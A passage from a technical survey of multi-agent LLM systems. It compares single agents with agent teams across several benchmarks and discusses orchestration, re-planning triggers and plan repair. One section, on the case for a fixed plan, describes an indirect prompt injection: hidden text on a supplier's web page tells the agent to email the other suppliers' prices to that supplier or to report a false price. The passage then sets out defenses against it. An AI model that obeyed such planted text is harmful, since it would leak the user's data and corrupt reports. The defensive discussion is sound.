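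*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* addresses the objection that a team of agents does better only because it uses more computing. Its system, CAID, from the previous section, beat a single agent by 14.3 percentage points on writing Python libraries and by 26.7 on reproducing research papers. Letting the single agent run for more steps didn't close the gap, because it went in circles or broke working code. Geng, who wrote up the results, recommends switching to several agents as soon as one agent stalls on a long task. The CAID figures quoted earlier show a gain of only 6 points, so the larger gains may come from the models that benefited most. Neubig is a co-author, and OpenHands published the write-up on the same blog where the case for single agents had appeared.

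Cognition has also changed its position. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that several agents now work well if "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that one agent makes all the changes and the others contribute advice. In one arrangement, a second agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per set of changes, 58% of them severe. The review works best when the second agent knows nothing of the coder's history, the opposite of sharing full context. Yan attributes this partly to context rot, which the reviewer avoids by starting fresh.

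Cognition also runs a manager agent that hands parts of a large job to child agents. This looks closer to what the 2025 essay warned against, and Yan reports that making it coherent took a lot of work. Yan still considers unstructured swarms a distraction, and notes that the famous demonstrations all had a simple test of success, which most real software lacks.

Researchers still disagree about whether a single agent could have used the same tokens equally well. If it could, parallel agents offer only speed. A fair test therefore has to give both setups the same token budget, or at least report how many tokens each used.

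### Five layouts on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with the four multi-agent layouts from the first section (independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid). They first published the comparison in December 2025 and have since extended it. They used six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of layout, model and benchmark. Every layout had the same prompts and tools, and each team had the same total number of steps as the single agent.

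| Benchmark | One agent's success rate | Relative change with several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (an analyst's questions) | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

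These changes are relative. On Finance Agent, the centralized layout raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, so the 80.8% gain is about 28 percentage points. Using several agents lowered performance by 0.3% on average across all benchmarks and layouts.

The logs show why the two extremes differ. In PlanCraft, a single agent making a diorite wall looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The centralized team assigned one worker to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting. Looking up the recipe takes a single call and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third worker did anything useful. The messages between the agents used up budget they needed for reasoning.

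In Finance Agent, the single agent searched for news about a merger, then for official filings, and then followed one lead at a time for five more turns, but its research was still not broad enough. The centralized team assigned regulation and news, official filings, and the effects on operations to separate workers. The workers could start without each other's results, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

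The PlanCraft result is limited in two ways. Kim and colleagues imposed each layout, so the agents had to divide a three-step job. An orchestrator that could decline to delegate would avoid much of this loss. Kim and colleagues' explanation for the result is also partly an interpretation after the fact. They scored every benchmark for difficulty and for how much its steps depend on one another, and Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) scored almost the same despite their opposite results. They attribute the difference to how easily the tasks split into independent parts, which the score doesn't capture.

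The token budgets may also have been less equal than intended. Kim and colleagues state that every system used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but they also report that a single agent achieved 3.1 times as many successes per token as a centralized team, although the two succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 46.3%). Both can be true only if the 4,800 figure leaves out many of the tokens the team used, perhaps those in the messages its members read. In that case, the gains on Finance Agent took more tokens than the comparison suggests.

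### The 17-fold error figure

In this study, independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and a single agent on 53.4%, so the independent agents failed 1.18 times as often. The study's often-quoted finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times can't refer to a ratio of these failure rates, because even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often as the single agent.

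The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work arises when coordination between agents fails. On this measure, the centralized layout scored 4.4, the hybrid 5.1 and the decentralized 7.8. Kim and colleagues also calculate the plain ratio of task failures and get about 1.1 to 1.3. However, their summary describes the 17.2 as mistakes that cascade into the final output, which can lead readers to misread it.

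The independent layout is also deliberately weak, because its last step joins the agents' outputs without comparing them, so no agent can notice that another is wrong. Where an orchestrator or other agents checked the work, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% on Finance Agent, whose numerical answers are easy to check. The log-based estimate did not help predict success once the other measures were in the model (p = 0.66). Kim and colleagues conclude that extra messages and lower efficiency explain the differences between layouts better than the spread of errors does.

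### Rules for choosing a layout

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict the success rate of any combination from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. The formula explained 37% of the variation in success rates among combinations not used to fit it (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A version without the coordination measures explained 36%, so those measures added almost nothing to the prediction.

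The formula was better at ranking layouts. It picked the best-performing layout for 87% of the combinations held back from the fitting. Those combinations came from the same six benchmarks as the fitting data, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the formula predicts actual success rates poorly on new benchmarks.

The paper's most practical rule is that extra agents are no longer worth adding once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. The rule comes from a term in the paper's statistical model showing that more agents help less where one agent already does well. After corrections for multiple testing and for having only six benchmarks, that term is only suggestive. The finding that survives both corrections, that a high single-agent score predicts a high score in general, is unsurprising. The benchmarks also fit the rule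 only loosely. A single agent solved 34% of Terminal-Bench, well below the threshold, yet no layout there is reported to have gained more than 2%.

The tests on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench also used only 20 tasks per combination, so each result has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The models tested ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all much less capable than those of late 2026.

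Adding agents helped only up to a point. On one test, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's decentralized team peaked with fewer. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) found in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising. Their test didn't measure quality.

### Coding with and without subagents

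In November 2026, Zhang and two co-authors published a comparison that uses much newer models and tracks cost throughout. Agents had to build a whole program or library from scratch. On NL2Repo, the agent gets a written specification of a Python library. On ProgramBench, it also gets a working copy of the program it has to rebuild, which it can run but not read. The score is the share of hidden tests that the finished code passes.

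They used Codex in both set-ups. One agent either worked alone or received a sentence allowing it to delegate to subagents, up to 20 at a time, when that was useful. On 30 tasks drawn at random from each benchmark, the agents that could delegate did so every time with GPT-5.6 Sol, typically starting 7 to 10 subagents. In these results, subagents used the same model as the main agent:

| Benchmark and model | Score, one agent | Score, with subagents | Minutes, one agent / with subagents | Cost of subagents, relative to one agent |
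|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 27 / 19 | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 39 / 40 | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 18 / 24 | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 61 / 52 | 2.6 times |

The team scored 1 to 5 points higher than the single agent on average. More than half of the largest gain came from one task, a program named hush, where the single agent scored 13% and the team 88%. The median gain with GPT-6.1 Sol was 1.5 points. Two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, and on 10 of the 30 tasks, a different set-up won when the comparison was repeated.

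Subagents did not reliably save time either. On NL2Repo, whose tests check modules separately, the team had 47% of the tests passing after 5 minutes, compared with 17% for the single agent. On ProgramBench, the tests run the complete program, so nothing passes until some file connects the modules. The team's main agent wrote that file after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for the single agent, and the team had no early lead.

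At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the team. With GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, the single agent had reached 68% after $3 of work, while the team was still at 0% because it hadn't yet built a working program. This comparison is harsh on the team, since nobody would stop it at that point. A fairer one is between a full team run, which cost $18.32 on ProgramBench, and three single runs, which cost about the same at $5.69 each.

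If the scores of repeated runs follow a bell curve, an average difference of 7 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 6 points. The best of three runs should then beat the average run by about 5 points, more than the 1.2 points that subagents added. The real gain would be smaller, because a user would have to pick the best run without seeing the hidden tests.

### Why subagents helped on hard tasks

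On ProgramBench, subagents helped most on the tasks that the benchmark rates as hard. On one of these, a database schema tool called atlas, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent declared the job finished with code that passed 47% of the hidden tests, while the team reached 77%. Zhang and the co-authors suspected that the single agent had stopped too soon, so they told a single agent to try every command and option of the original program first and check its own program against the results. With this one added instruction, it reached 75%.

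Self-checking is the first of three proposed explanations. All 17 single-agent runs on seven hard tasks stopped right after a check passed. On a database tool called skeema, the agent's own tests never connected to a database. Across 16 hard tasks, the extra instruction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%, while subagents raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%.

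The evidence for self-checking is weaker than the atlas case suggests. The median gain was 1.3 points from the instruction and 4.9 from subagents, so a few tasks like atlas account for much of the instruction's average gain. The instruction did little for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The gains also don't closely follow the amount of checking. With GPT-5.6 Sol, teams compared their program with the original about as often as single agents did (a median of 17 times against 15) and gained 8.8 points. With GPT-6.1 Sol, teams compared them three times as often as single agents did (56 against 19) and gained 2.8 points.

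The second explanation is fresh context. A single agent that restarted with an empty conversation made faster early progress than one that carried on. On delta, a program for viewing differences between files, a resumed GPT-6.1 Sol session spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one item left open in its notes, and six hours later it passed the same tests as before. Fresh sessions looked at the program more broadly and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. A team started from the same code raised the score sooner, but not by more at equal cost. A single agent can therefore get the benefit of fresh context by restarting.

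The third is modularity, or how finely the code is divided into parts. In runs that continued for hours, the team clearly beat the single agent at equal cost only on delta. There, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent working alone put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team wrote 22 files. This is only a correlation between modular code and a higher score. As a control on delta, Zhang and colleagues gave a single agent the team's instruction to split the work into modules and test each one, but no subagents. The instruction accounted for at most a quarter of the team's lead after four hours.

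Splitting code into modules also created some failures of the kind described in the previous section. On a Solidity compiler, the team's main agent added an error check that rejected every import line. It then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and didn't notice the problem. The team finished 20 points below the single agent, though most of that gap came from tests that the team's code had never passed. On an interpreter for the language Lua, the main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to a structure inside the core, and no agent provided it. This omission accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed.

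Results on other products were similar. With Claude Code and Opus 5.5, subagents raised the average on ten ProgramBench tasks from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. Nearly all of the gain came from three hard tasks, which improved by 13 to 19 points. On six others, the main agent started at most two subagents, and scores with and without subagents were within 2 points of each other. Subagents brought no gain on NL2Repo. A study by Samway and colleagues, which ran its own team of agents on all 200 ProgramBench tasks, found the largest gains on easy tasks, so difficulty alone doesn't reliably predict how much parallel agents will help.

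### How well models orchestrate

A team's result also depends on how well the orchestrator divides and combines the work. Gao and colleagues tested this with 400 problems of eight types. The orchestrator could not use tools, answer by itself or see some of the information. It had to create workers, choose their models from a fixed pool and combine their results. Only the orchestrator's model changed, so differences in the scores reflect orchestration.

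GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 across the eight types, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.5, and the small orchestrator Qwen3-30B averaged 25.2. Qwen3-30B often cost more than a larger model from the same family and did worse. Running more workers at once didn't guarantee a faster result. Kimi K2.5 kept the most workers busy, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number because there was less waiting and repeated work.

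Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade each stage. Combining the workers' results scored lower than dividing the task or assigning the parts. The problem was worst for long surveys written from several papers and for tables filled in from web searches. In the supplier report, the combining stage is the comparison, where the mixed currencies would cause errors.

The study also includes scores for single models, which are far lower, averaging 18 to 24. These are the cheaper models from the worker pool, so the gap isn't evidence that swarms beat a single strong agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 gives a more informative comparison because it was tested both as an orchestrator, where it averaged 33.1, and alone, where it averaged 23.8. It gained most on questions about more than 24 documents with over 200,000 tokens of text, rising from 16 to 40. On downloading batches of files, it did better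 alone, scoring 40 against 34. However, the two setups didn't cost the same, and the orchestrator could assign work to models other than Haiku.

### Which tasks gain, and for how long

Parallel agents brought the clearest gains on tasks that consisted mostly of reading, when different agents could read different things. Examples are Finance Agent, the S&P 500 boards and the questions about many documents. Each worker condenses a lot of material into a short answer, and the answers seldom conflict. A team can also help when the material outgrows one context window, because a single agent would have to discard some of it.

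Parallel agents are also more likely to help when a single agent stops too early or goes in circles, as on atlas and delta. But telling the agent to check more carefully, or restarting it, may fix this for less money, so a developer should try those first. Parallel agents are most likely to do worse when there are few steps and each depends on the one before, as in PlanCraft, or when several agents change parts of the same thing. In the second case, Yan's compromise of one writer with several advisers is probably the safest choice. It still uses extra agents but avoids conflicts between their edits.

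It is unclear whether the gain from subagents disappears as models improve. On the 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, the average gain fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. On atlas, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% alone, and subagents added 2 points. But on the ten of those tasks that were in the random sample, the median gain rose over the same three generations, from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points. Two runs of the same task often differ by 7 points, so three generations and so few tasks aren't enough to show whether the gain is shrinking or growing.

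In web research, there is better evidence that a single agent is catching up. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes tests on BrowseComp in which an agent summarised its own history whenever its context filled up. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its budget, but Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. In 2025, Anthropic argued for a team on the grounds that one agent couldn't make use of more tokens, and this limit has weakened. Subagents still improved Opus 4.6's results by 2.8% over its best single-agent runs. This isn't directly comparable with the 90.2% from 2025, which came from a different test.

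With three suppliers, one agent can read all the documents in a single context window, so a parallel plan would probably finish sooner but not give the manager a better report. With 300 suppliers, the documents would overflow the window, so separate workers should also improve the report, as long as the orchestrator tells them which currency and year to use.

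## What re-planning is and what sets it off

A model usually writes a plan before any worker has opened a document, so the plan may not fit what the workers find. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, define re-planning exactly for a plan that is a list of steps. If $p_i^{(t)}$ is step $i$ of the plan after the agent has taken $t$ steps, then

$$p_i^{(t)} = \begin{cases} p_i^{(t-1)} & \text{if } i \le t \\ \text{a step chosen by the planner} & \text{if } i > t. \end{cases}$$

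The planner bases its choice on the goal, the old plan and everything that has happened so far. It leaves completed steps alone and may rewrite any remaining step. In a dependency graph, it can also add or remove subtasks, change the dependencies between them and have a finished subtask run again.

### Retries, self-criticism and acting without a plan

If the connection drops during the search for supplier B's prices, the system can run the search again. This is a retry, and the plan stays the same. A retry only helps if the same attempt could turn out differently. If supplier B doesn't publish its prices, repeating the search won't find them. APWA (Rose et al.) leaves retries to the executor and changes of plan to the manager.

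In self-criticism, an agent reviews its own output and rewrites it. For example, the worker on supplier A might find that it copied the price of a box and replace it with the price of one unit. This corrects the result without changing the plan. Self-criticism becomes part of re-planning only when the agent uses what it found to change the remaining steps.

A step-by-step agent such as ReAct changes course constantly but has no list of later steps to revise. If a search for supplier B's price returns a useless brochure, the agent may well search again, as a re-planning system would. But it has no record that a later comparison needs that price, so it can more easily move on without it.

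Some systems also improve a plan before carrying it out. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a verifier that inspects the plan and a refiner that fixes the problems the verifier finds. Re-planning, by contrast, can use results from the work.

### One re-planning cycle

Suppose the worker researching supplier B returns a brochure with no prices, and the search tool reports no error. The orchestrator checks the brochure against what the search should have achieved, so the plan has to state the purpose of the search as well as the action. The brochure satisfies "find supplier B's documents" but not "find a document with supplier B's 2026 unit price".

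The orchestrator then decides what to do. It can continue if the purchasing manager would accept a report on two suppliers, or retry if the right page was temporarily down. Otherwise it revises the plan, for example by adding a search of supplier B's online shop and making the extraction depend on that search. The lanes for A and C stay as they were. (How far a revision should reach is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

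Finally, the scheduler works out again which subtasks are ready, and work resumes. The comparison waits for the longer lane to finish. If the extra search takes 2 minutes, the report is ready after 16 minutes instead of 14, plus the time the model spends re-planning.

The check is the hardest part to get right. APWA's manager can write an "output contract" that describes the data that must exist before the job counts as finished, and the system compares this description with the data it has. A contract that requires a price for every supplier would catch the brochure but not a price in the wrong currency.

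### Magentic-One's ledgers and stall counter

Magentic-One (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) keeps its plan and its progress in two records called ledgers. The orchestrator first fills a task ledger with the facts it has, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses. It then adds a plan that assigns each step to an agent. The plan is a hint that the agents don't have to follow exactly.

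Before each action, the orchestrator fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions:

- Has the team completed the request?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

If the team is going in circles or making no progress, the orchestrator adds one to a stall counter. In the experiments, once the counter went above 2, the orchestrator worked out what might have gone wrong, what the team had learned and what to do differently, then updated the task ledger and revised the plan. All the agents cleared their contexts before starting the new plan.

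Clearing the contexts removes the record of failed attempts. This may help, since Sinha and colleagues found that some models make more mistakes after reading their own earlier ones. But the agents also lose anything that the orchestrator did not copy into the ledger. If a worker had found the address of supplier B's online shop, another worker might have to find it again.

The counter goes up when a team is stuck, but a team can also make steady progress on the wrong thing. If the extraction for supplier A returns the wrong price, the comparison can still start on time, and the orchestrator has no reason to count a stall.

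Performance on GAIA fell by 31% when Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a simple one that only chose which agent should act next. The change removed the plan, ledgers, loop detection and instructions to workers together, so the result doesn't show how much re-planning contributed.

Microsoft has since built the design into its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, and announced a stable version in *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026). Developers set limits on rounds, consecutive stalls and plan resets, which are 10, 3 and 2 in Microsoft's example. A person can also approve each plan or ask for changes. Microsoft cautions that nobody has tested how well this orchestration performs outside the original Magentic-One design.

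### Flow's graph

*Flow* (Niu, Song and colleagues, 2025) stores the plan as a dependency graph that a program can read. Each subtask's entry contains its requirements, status, output and assigned agent, the subtasks that depend on it, and the number of unfinished subtasks it is waiting for.

After each subtask in Flow, a model checks whether the result meets the requirements and reviews the whole graph. It can add, delete, edit or rerun subtasks, or assign them to other agents. In a test where Flow had to build a conference website, the first subtask defined the site's structure, which was enough to start on the styling, so the model redrew the graph without adding any subtasks. In another test, on the board game gobang, the subtasks for the interface and the computer opponent finished without producing any output, so the model added two subtasks to replace them.

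For each update, the model writes several candidate graphs, and the program keeps the one with the highest parallelism, which is the number of subtasks divided by the number of steps they take. If two graphs tie, it keeps the one whose subtasks have the most similar numbers of arrows. This rule could reject a repair. The original supplier plan has 8 subtasks in 4 steps and scores 2. With the extra search for supplier B, it has 9 subtasks in 5 steps and scores 1.8. If both were candidates, the program would choose the plan without the repair. Flow therefore depends on the model proposing only graphs that fix the problem.

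To test the updates, Niu and colleagues replaced some subtask outputs with "none" and compared Flow with a version that could not change its graph:

| Task | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Conference website | 46% | 87% |
| Gobang game | 0% | 93% |
| Presentation slides | 67% | 93% |

The gains are large, but an empty result is one of the easiest failures to notice. A wrong price in the right format would be a harder test. Each figure also comes from only five trials. The models were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

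### When other branches are still running

Magentic-One runs only one agent at a time, so it never has to change a plan while other workers are busy. APWA avoids the problem by re-planning between rounds, though its manager may have to wait for the slowest worker. A system that starts subtasks as soon as they are ready has to decide, when it re-plans, what to do with workers that are still running.

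When the search for supplier B returns the brochure, workers may already be extracting the figures for A and C. The revision doesn't affect their inputs or instructions, so they should continue. But if the extraction for A turns up a notice that A has bought C and will take over its orders, the extraction for C is no longer needed and the orchestrator should stop it.

The choice is less obvious when a revision changes what a running worker should deliver. Suppose the worker on B is 2 minutes into a 3-minute extraction of prices in dollars when the orchestrator decides that all prices must be in euros. Letting it finish takes 1 more minute, plus perhaps half a minute to convert the figures, while starting again takes 3 minutes. In general, the worker should continue if finishing and correcting the result would take less time than a new attempt.

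The orchestrator can keep a finished result if nothing that result relied on has changed, and sometimes it can keep part of a bad result. For example, a brochure with no prices may still list delivery times. The orchestrator should also record which plan each result belongs to, because a worker that started under the old plan may report after the new plan is in place and overwrite a newer figure.

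Stopping a worker that only reads documents wastes some tokens, but stopping one halfway through a change to a shared spreadsheet could leave the data inconsistent. It is safer to let that worker finish or undo the change first. CoAgent, described earlier, lets the running agent decide how much of its own work to redo.

### What can trigger a new plan

The simplest trigger is the end of a step. Lu and colleagues' agent updates its plan after every action, and Flow reviews its graph after every subtask, though it may leave the graph unchanged. Data Interpreter, as Niu and colleagues describe it, changes its plan mainly when a subtask fails to execute. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) presents BayesBeliefAgent, which waits to re-plan until evidence contradicts an assumption behind what it is doing.

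| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | Lu and colleagues' agent, Flow | The system pays for a planning call each time |
| Fixed intervals | A new plan every ten steps | The plan can be out of date until the next update |
| An error | Data Interpreter | A silent failure produces no error |
| Lack of progress | Magentic-One | The team wastes several rounds first, and may be confidently wrong |
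| Contradicting evidence | BayesBeliefAgent | The system needs a clear expectation to compare with the evidence |

In the supplier report, only a content check would catch the brochure early. An error-based trigger would miss it, and a stall counter might trigger re-planning only after several failed attempts to extract a price.

### Updating the plan more or less often

Lu and colleagues tested how often to update a plan with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model they had trained to plan and act. They ran the test in BabyAI, where an agent moves around a simulated grid and follows instructions such as picking up an object.

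| Plan updated | Score | Average steps per task | Approximate updates per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 68.2% | 15.8 | 16 |
| Every 2 steps | 62.6% | 18.2 | 9 |
| Every 5 steps | 53.3% | 24.5 | 5 |

Updating the plan every five steps instead of every step lowered the score by 14.96 percentage points, a relative drop of about 22%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to decisions based on outdated plans. The agent also needed more steps to do the same work, which offset some of the savings from fewer planning calls.

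This is a narrow test. The model had learned to act with a plan that changed after every step, so the other two settings were unfamiliar to it. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, simulated the environment and judged the results. The 68.2% also appears in the paper's main results, where the score is an average of task completion and efficiency. If the same measure applies here, longer routes lowered the score even when the agent finished the task.

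### Waiting for a contradiction

Goel and colleagues used Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. One player was a language-model agent that chose tasks lasting many moves, such as chopping or plating. The other was an unfamiliar partner with its own preferences. The agent could see its partner's moves but not its partner's intentions.

BayesBeliefAgent estimates the probability of each task $\psi$ that the partner might be doing. It starts from its earlier estimate $b_{\text{old}}$ and multiplies by the probability of the partner's recent moves $a_1, \dots, a_n$ under that task:

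$$b_{\text{new}}(\psi) \propto b_{\text{old}}(\psi) \prod_{l=1}^{n} P(a_l \mid \psi).$$

Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its partner is chopping and a 20% chance that it is plating. The partner then walks to the plates, which it would do with 5% probability if it were chopping and 60% if it were plating. The probability that it is chopping falls to $0.04 / (0.04 + 0.12)$, or 25%.

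The agent checks for a contradiction before it updates its estimate of what the partner is doing. Under the old estimate, the partner's move had a probability of only 5%, so it counts as a surprise. Once the agent believes that the partner is plating, the move no longer looks surprising. A surprise leads to a new plan only if the old estimate was stable and confident, the agent is in the middle of a task, and it hasn't re-planned very recently.

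Goel and colleagues compared this with three other triggers: every ten steps, whenever the partner finished a task or held a relevant item, and whenever a separate language model recommended it. In a kitchen with an open layout and partners who preferred plating and washing, these were the results:

| Trigger | Average reward | Re-plans per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 1,533 | 2 |
| Every ten steps | 1,490 | 43 |
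| Finished task or held item | 1,510 | 169 |
| Language model judge | 1,480 | 119 |

The rewards are practically the same, since the standard deviation for BayesBeliefAgent alone was 410. The reduction in planning calls is clear, but this was one of nine combinations of kitchen and partner group. In three of the others, a different trigger led to noticeably higher rewards. For example, with partners who preferred chopping and cooking in the open kitchen, the reward was 515 for re-planning every ten steps and 337 for waiting for a contradiction. In three more, all the methods scored below 20, no more than the reward for one delivered dish, so the differences mean little.

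The experiment also separated knowing that a plan is out of date from changing it. An earlier agent, ProAgent, identified its partner's task about as accurately as BayesBeliefAgent in the open kitchen (78% against 79%). But when it was right about the partner, it still chose or continued an unsuitable task 41% of the time, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent. An orchestrator could similarly note that supplier B's document has no prices and then run the extraction anyway.

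These results are compatible with those from BabyAI. Lu and colleagues varied a fixed schedule and didn't test re-planning triggered by evidence, while Goel and colleagues' agent worked on longer tasks that were harmful to interrupt. Neither experiment involved an orchestrator with several workers on office tasks. For that setting, a sensible starting point is to check every result and change the plan only when the check finds a problem that affects later steps.

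### The case for a fixed plan

Del Rosario and colleagues argue that a plan written once is predictable, so a person can inspect the steps before they run and compare them with the log afterwards. Planning once also saves money, because the system calls an expensive planning model only once and can leave the steps to smaller models or ordinary code.

Their main argument concerns security. Text on a website or in a document may contain instructions aimed at the agent, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Suppose supplier B's page contains hidden text telling the agent to email the other suppliers' prices to B. A step-by-step agent reads this text before it chooses its next action and may obey. An agent with a fixed plan has already chosen its actions, so the text can't make it email B unless the plan already includes that step.

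A fixed plan doesn't protect the data that passes between steps. The hidden text could make the extraction worker report a price of one euro, and the comparison would then rank B first. If the plan ends by emailing the report to the purchasing manager, the attacker's text might also appear in that email.

Re-planning weakens this protection whenever the planner reads results from outside, because text hidden in them can influence the next version of the plan. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a design that would limit this influence. A separate model without access to important tools reads the documents and returns only structured data, such as a number and a currency, so the planner never sees the original text. They also recommend giving each step only the tools it needs and asking a person to approve risky actions.

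An agent with a fixed plan keeps following it even when the plan is bad. Del Rosario and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend re-planning when a step fails, because a planner that sees the whole task can choose another tool or change the later steps. Their paper is a guide with code and doesn't measure how often either approach goes wrong. A fixed plan seems most suitable when the steps are known in advance and the documents come from unknown sources.

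### When to stop repairing

A system that checks and repairs its work needs a rule for stopping, because a repair can damage something that was already right. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, propose one for loops in which a verifier judges a plan and a repairer rewrites it. Let $b$ be the probability that the current plan is right, $\alpha$ the chance that a repair fixes a wrong plan, and $\beta$ the chance that it breaks a right one. One more repair changes the probability of having a right plan by

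$$G = (1-b)\,\alpha - b\,\beta .$$

This is positive only while $b$ is below $\alpha / (\alpha + \beta)$. If repairs fix half of wrong plans and break a tenth of right ones, the system should stop repairing once it is 83% sure the plan is right. At 70%, another repair adds 8 percentage points to the chance that the plan is right, while at 90% it subtracts 4.

The system can't observe $b$, so it runs the verifier on each plan eight times and estimates $b$ from the number of approvals and the verifier's error rates. This works badly when the verifier approves right and wrong plans about equally often. For such cases, Wu and colleagues offer a more cautious rule that keeps the best plan so far and replaces it only if a new one gets at least five more approvals out of eight.

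They tested both rules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a "plan" is a worked solution. In the stress tests, they deliberately made repair unreliable. The table shows the share of correct solutions:

| Setting | No repair | Five repairs | Calculated stopping | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, favourable | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, stress test | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
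| Llama 3 8B, stress test | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

In the stress test with Qwen, the calculated stopping rule beat five repairs by 60.6 percentage points. But five repairs is a weak baseline because it rewrites the solution five times even if the verifier approves it. Stopping as soon as most of the eight verdicts were approvals scored 69.0%, only 3.2 points less than the calculated rule. The calculated rule's lead over no repair was within the margin of error, so its main benefit was avoiding damage from repairs.

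In the favourable setting, repairs rarely broke a correct solution, and repeating them was the best choice. Repeated repair did not improve the results in any of the other seven settings. A better verifier doesn't prevent the damage if the system repairs regardless of the verdict. With a much stronger verifier, five repairs still cut accuracy from 72.7% to 9.7%.

These were small, older models, and a solution to a mathematics problem is much simpler than a plan for several workers. The calculation also needs up to 300 labelled examples of plans before and after repair, which few developers will have. The cautious rule is easier to apply to re-planning. Under this rule, a system keeps the old plan unless there is clear evidence that the new one is better, and it limits the number of attempts.

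A system with a limit also needs a rule for what to deliver when it reaches that limit. Magentic-One's orchestrator reviews the record and gives either an answer or its best guess. Guessing on a benchmark question carries no penalty. In the supplier report, a guessed price for B would look the same as one from a price list, so the report should mark the price as missing.

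## How much of a plan to change after a failure

Once a check has found a problem in a running workflow, the orchestrator has to decide how much of the plan to change. A small change keeps most of the finished work but may leave the cause of the problem in place. A new plan can remove the cause, but it costs more to write and may discard results that were fine. If the search for supplier B returns a brochure with no prices, the possible responses run from small to large:

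| Response | What changes | In the supplier report |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Nothing | Run the same search again |
| Swap one step | The tool or method of one subtask | Search B's online shop instead of its document library |
| Plan repair | The damaged subtasks and their connections | Add a search for a reseller's price and feed it to the extraction for B |
| Full re-planning | Everything still to be done | Write a new plan that compares the suppliers topic by topic |
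| Give up or ask a person | The goal | Ask the manager whether a report on A and C would do |

*Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one task needs two of these responses. The user wants a seven-day trip for five people through three cities, with family accommodation, for at most $3,000. An agent searches for accommodation and transport, but its answer is cut off. Its inputs were fine, so a retry is enough. Later, another agent combines $2,880 of lodging with $720 of transport and exceeds the budget by $600. Both prices are correct, and no other lodging on the list is both cheap enough and suitable for a family, so repeating the last step would not help. The repair keeps the route and the transport and adds a new search for lodging under $2,280. This search finds lodging for $1,980, which brings the total to $2,700.

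In Sun and colleagues' system, the response to a failure depends on whether the failed step has all the inputs it needs. If it does, the system corrects that step. If an input is missing, the system adds subtasks or changes the unfinished part of the graph.

### What classical planning found

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) reviews earlier research on repairing plans in classical planners, which are programs that search for a series of actions leading from a given starting state to a goal. In 1995, Nebel and Koehler proved that, in the worst case, adapting an old plan takes at least as much computation as writing a new one. Changing the old plan as little as possible can be strictly harder than writing a new one, because the planner must find a plan that works and also make sure that no other working plan is closer to the old one. Repair may still save computation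 on ordinary problems, since these results cover only the worst case.

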